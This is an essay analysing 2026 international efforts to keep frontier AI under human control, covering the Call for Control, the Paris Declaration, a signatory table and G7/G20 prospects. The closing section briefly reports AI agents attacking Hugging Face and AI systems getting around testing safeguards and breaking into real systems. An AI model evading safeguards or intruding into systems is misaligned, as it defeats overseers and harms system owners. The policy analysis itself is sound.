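Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. A few days earlier, Støre had argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

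The comparison between AI models and arms is partly fair, and the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June shows that governments can treat models somewhat like arms. But a government can act only where it has authority. The Call's signatories therefore asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

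Kenya, whose president signed the Call, illustrates why. A Kenyan benefits office might buy software that runs on a California company's model. Kenya can refuse to buy the software and can regulate how the office uses it, but it has no practical way to inspect how the company trained the model, and it may have too few experts to test the finished model. An institution that verified the company's claims would give Kenya information that only the company and perhaps the US government have today.

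American officials could object that international inspectors would learn how to copy a frontier model or get around its safeguards, and that some might pass this on to a rival state. Limiting inspectors' access could reduce this risk. For example, they could run agreed tests on the company's own computers and take away only the results. A harder problem is that an institution without the United States and China would have few frontier models to inspect. The signatories only asked states to "explore" the idea, so they have not yet had to solve either problem.

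### What China has said

Chinese officials have spoken of human control over AI for years. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, said his government wanted more dialogue on how to keep AI under human control, and called AI governance "a common task faced by humanity". Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* also reports that some delegates were unhappy about China's presence.

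Wu's phrase supports negotiating in forums that include China from the start, because a government that had no part in drafting a text has little reason to sign it. But Wu did not explain which people should have control or what they should be able to do, and a speech from 2023 is weak evidence of what China would accept in 2027. China did later agree with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

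### Who signed what

The lists of signatories kept changing. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including the president of the European Commission, supported the Call. They came from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission.

Six governments supported the Paris Declaration on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list the Dutch government published the next day had nine, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The new text also added "verification" to the areas where the signatories wanted immediate results.

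In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, governments agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the statement's signatories.

| | Seoul statement (2024) | Call for Control (21 September 2026) | Paris Declaration (10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
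| **Canada** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **France** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Germany** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Italy** | Yes | No | No |
| **Japan** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **United States** | Yes | No | No |
| **EU** | Yes | Commission president | No |
| **China** | No | No | No |

All seven G7 members signed in Seoul, but only Canada signed both texts of 2026. A missing signature doesn't prove opposition. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* makes this point about France, which did not sign the Call but hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in that meeting although his government did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

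Australia, Canada and Germany, all G20 members, signed the Call less than three weeks after Chapel Hill. Signing was consistent with the G20 position. The G20 ministers had asked members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", but they also allowed for international discussions, which include exploring an institution. The two positions would conflict only if the institution gained the power to inspect a company against its government's wishes.

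### Meaning, authority and cost

"AI must remain under human control" could mean that a German recruiter can override a hiring tool, that an American agency tests models before release, or that a Chinese ministry can shut a service down. Officials from all three countries could sign a statement with that wording without changing their domestic rules.

Governments disagree about what human oversight means, and negotiators can make progress by being more specific. Data protection authorities from many countries did this in 2025, when the Global Privacy Assembly described what makes oversight of a decision meaningful. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained, which fits the American preference for national rules. But an agency can abstain for many reasons, including doubts about its mandate, so the abstention is weak evidence of what the US government thinks oversight means.

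Governments seem to disagree more about who has the authority to impose a requirement than about what human oversight means, and better definitions don't settle who has that authority. The main evidence is the record of the United States. In 2024 it backed human oversight in a UN resolution but reportedly resisted it in the Council of Europe's treaty. In 2026, under a different administration with different views of AI, it accepted a text on human control over autonomous weapons but helped to block a mandate for binding rules. Both administrations were more willing to recommend human involvement than to let a treaty require it.

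The dispute over authority is harder to settle because delay also does harm, as the Carolina Principles point out. If a screening tool would find 20 extra cancers a month, a hospital that waits six months for permission finds 120 of them late. A regulator has to consider those patients as well as the ones a badly supervised tool would harm, and the ministers didn't explain how to compare the two harms.

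The burden would also fall unevenly. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a duty to test models, admit inspectors or pause training would affect those two countries most. Finland and Kenya would get much of the protection and bear little of the burden, which makes it easier for them to sign than for the United States or China, though they may still be right about the risk.

Companies complain about the expense of following different rules in every country. *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian government speech on AI-enabled fraud, called this concern genuine but added that Norway could not deal with the problem alone. The complaint supports common rules at least as well as it supports fewer rules, since a company would probably prefer one test recognised in 40 countries to 40 different tests.

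### The prospects for 2027

In 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and Britain the G20. The G7 looks less likely than the G20 to produce a shared requirement, because its joint statements need American agreement and its recent ones have mostly been about adopting AI faster. Cooperation on testing is more likely, since the G7's digital ministers already planned to make risk assessment methods easier to compare. The United States could contribute a great deal if it were willing to share what it has so far kept secret about its pre-release tests.

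The G20 includes China, which makes it both the more useful forum and the more difficult one. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs both the United States and China on board. The United States and China seemed to be moving apart in mid-2026, judging by the title of Brookings' briefing for a July dialogue, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both have since backed the Carolina Principles, but these require very little of either country. TechRepublic attributes China's support to tactics, since both powers benefit from weak outside limits on their companies. This is one journalist's interpretation, though nothing in the principles contradicts it.

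Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would therefore have the best chance if it left authority with national governments. Each could promise that someone under its own jurisdiction can stop a frontier model, and that it will quickly warn the others when control fails. The United States showed in June that it can already force a company to withdraw a model. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because governments would have to decide whose experts get access. A binding duty on all G20 members by the end of 2027 is very unlikely.

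If the G20 can't agree, Britain could turn to a smaller group. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. These countries are large customers and could make outside testing a condition of selling to their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration even though the US government did not, so such a group can reach some American companies directly. The group would have much less influence over a developer that doesn't need its members' markets.

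A crisis could change these calculations. In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. Events over the following months partly tested this claim. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the Call's signatories cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. Such incidents seem to have been serious enough to produce a declaration within weeks, but not to persuade the United States or China to join. A worse incident might persuade them, but negotiators would then have to write rules in a hurry, using whatever definitions and tests they had already agreed.
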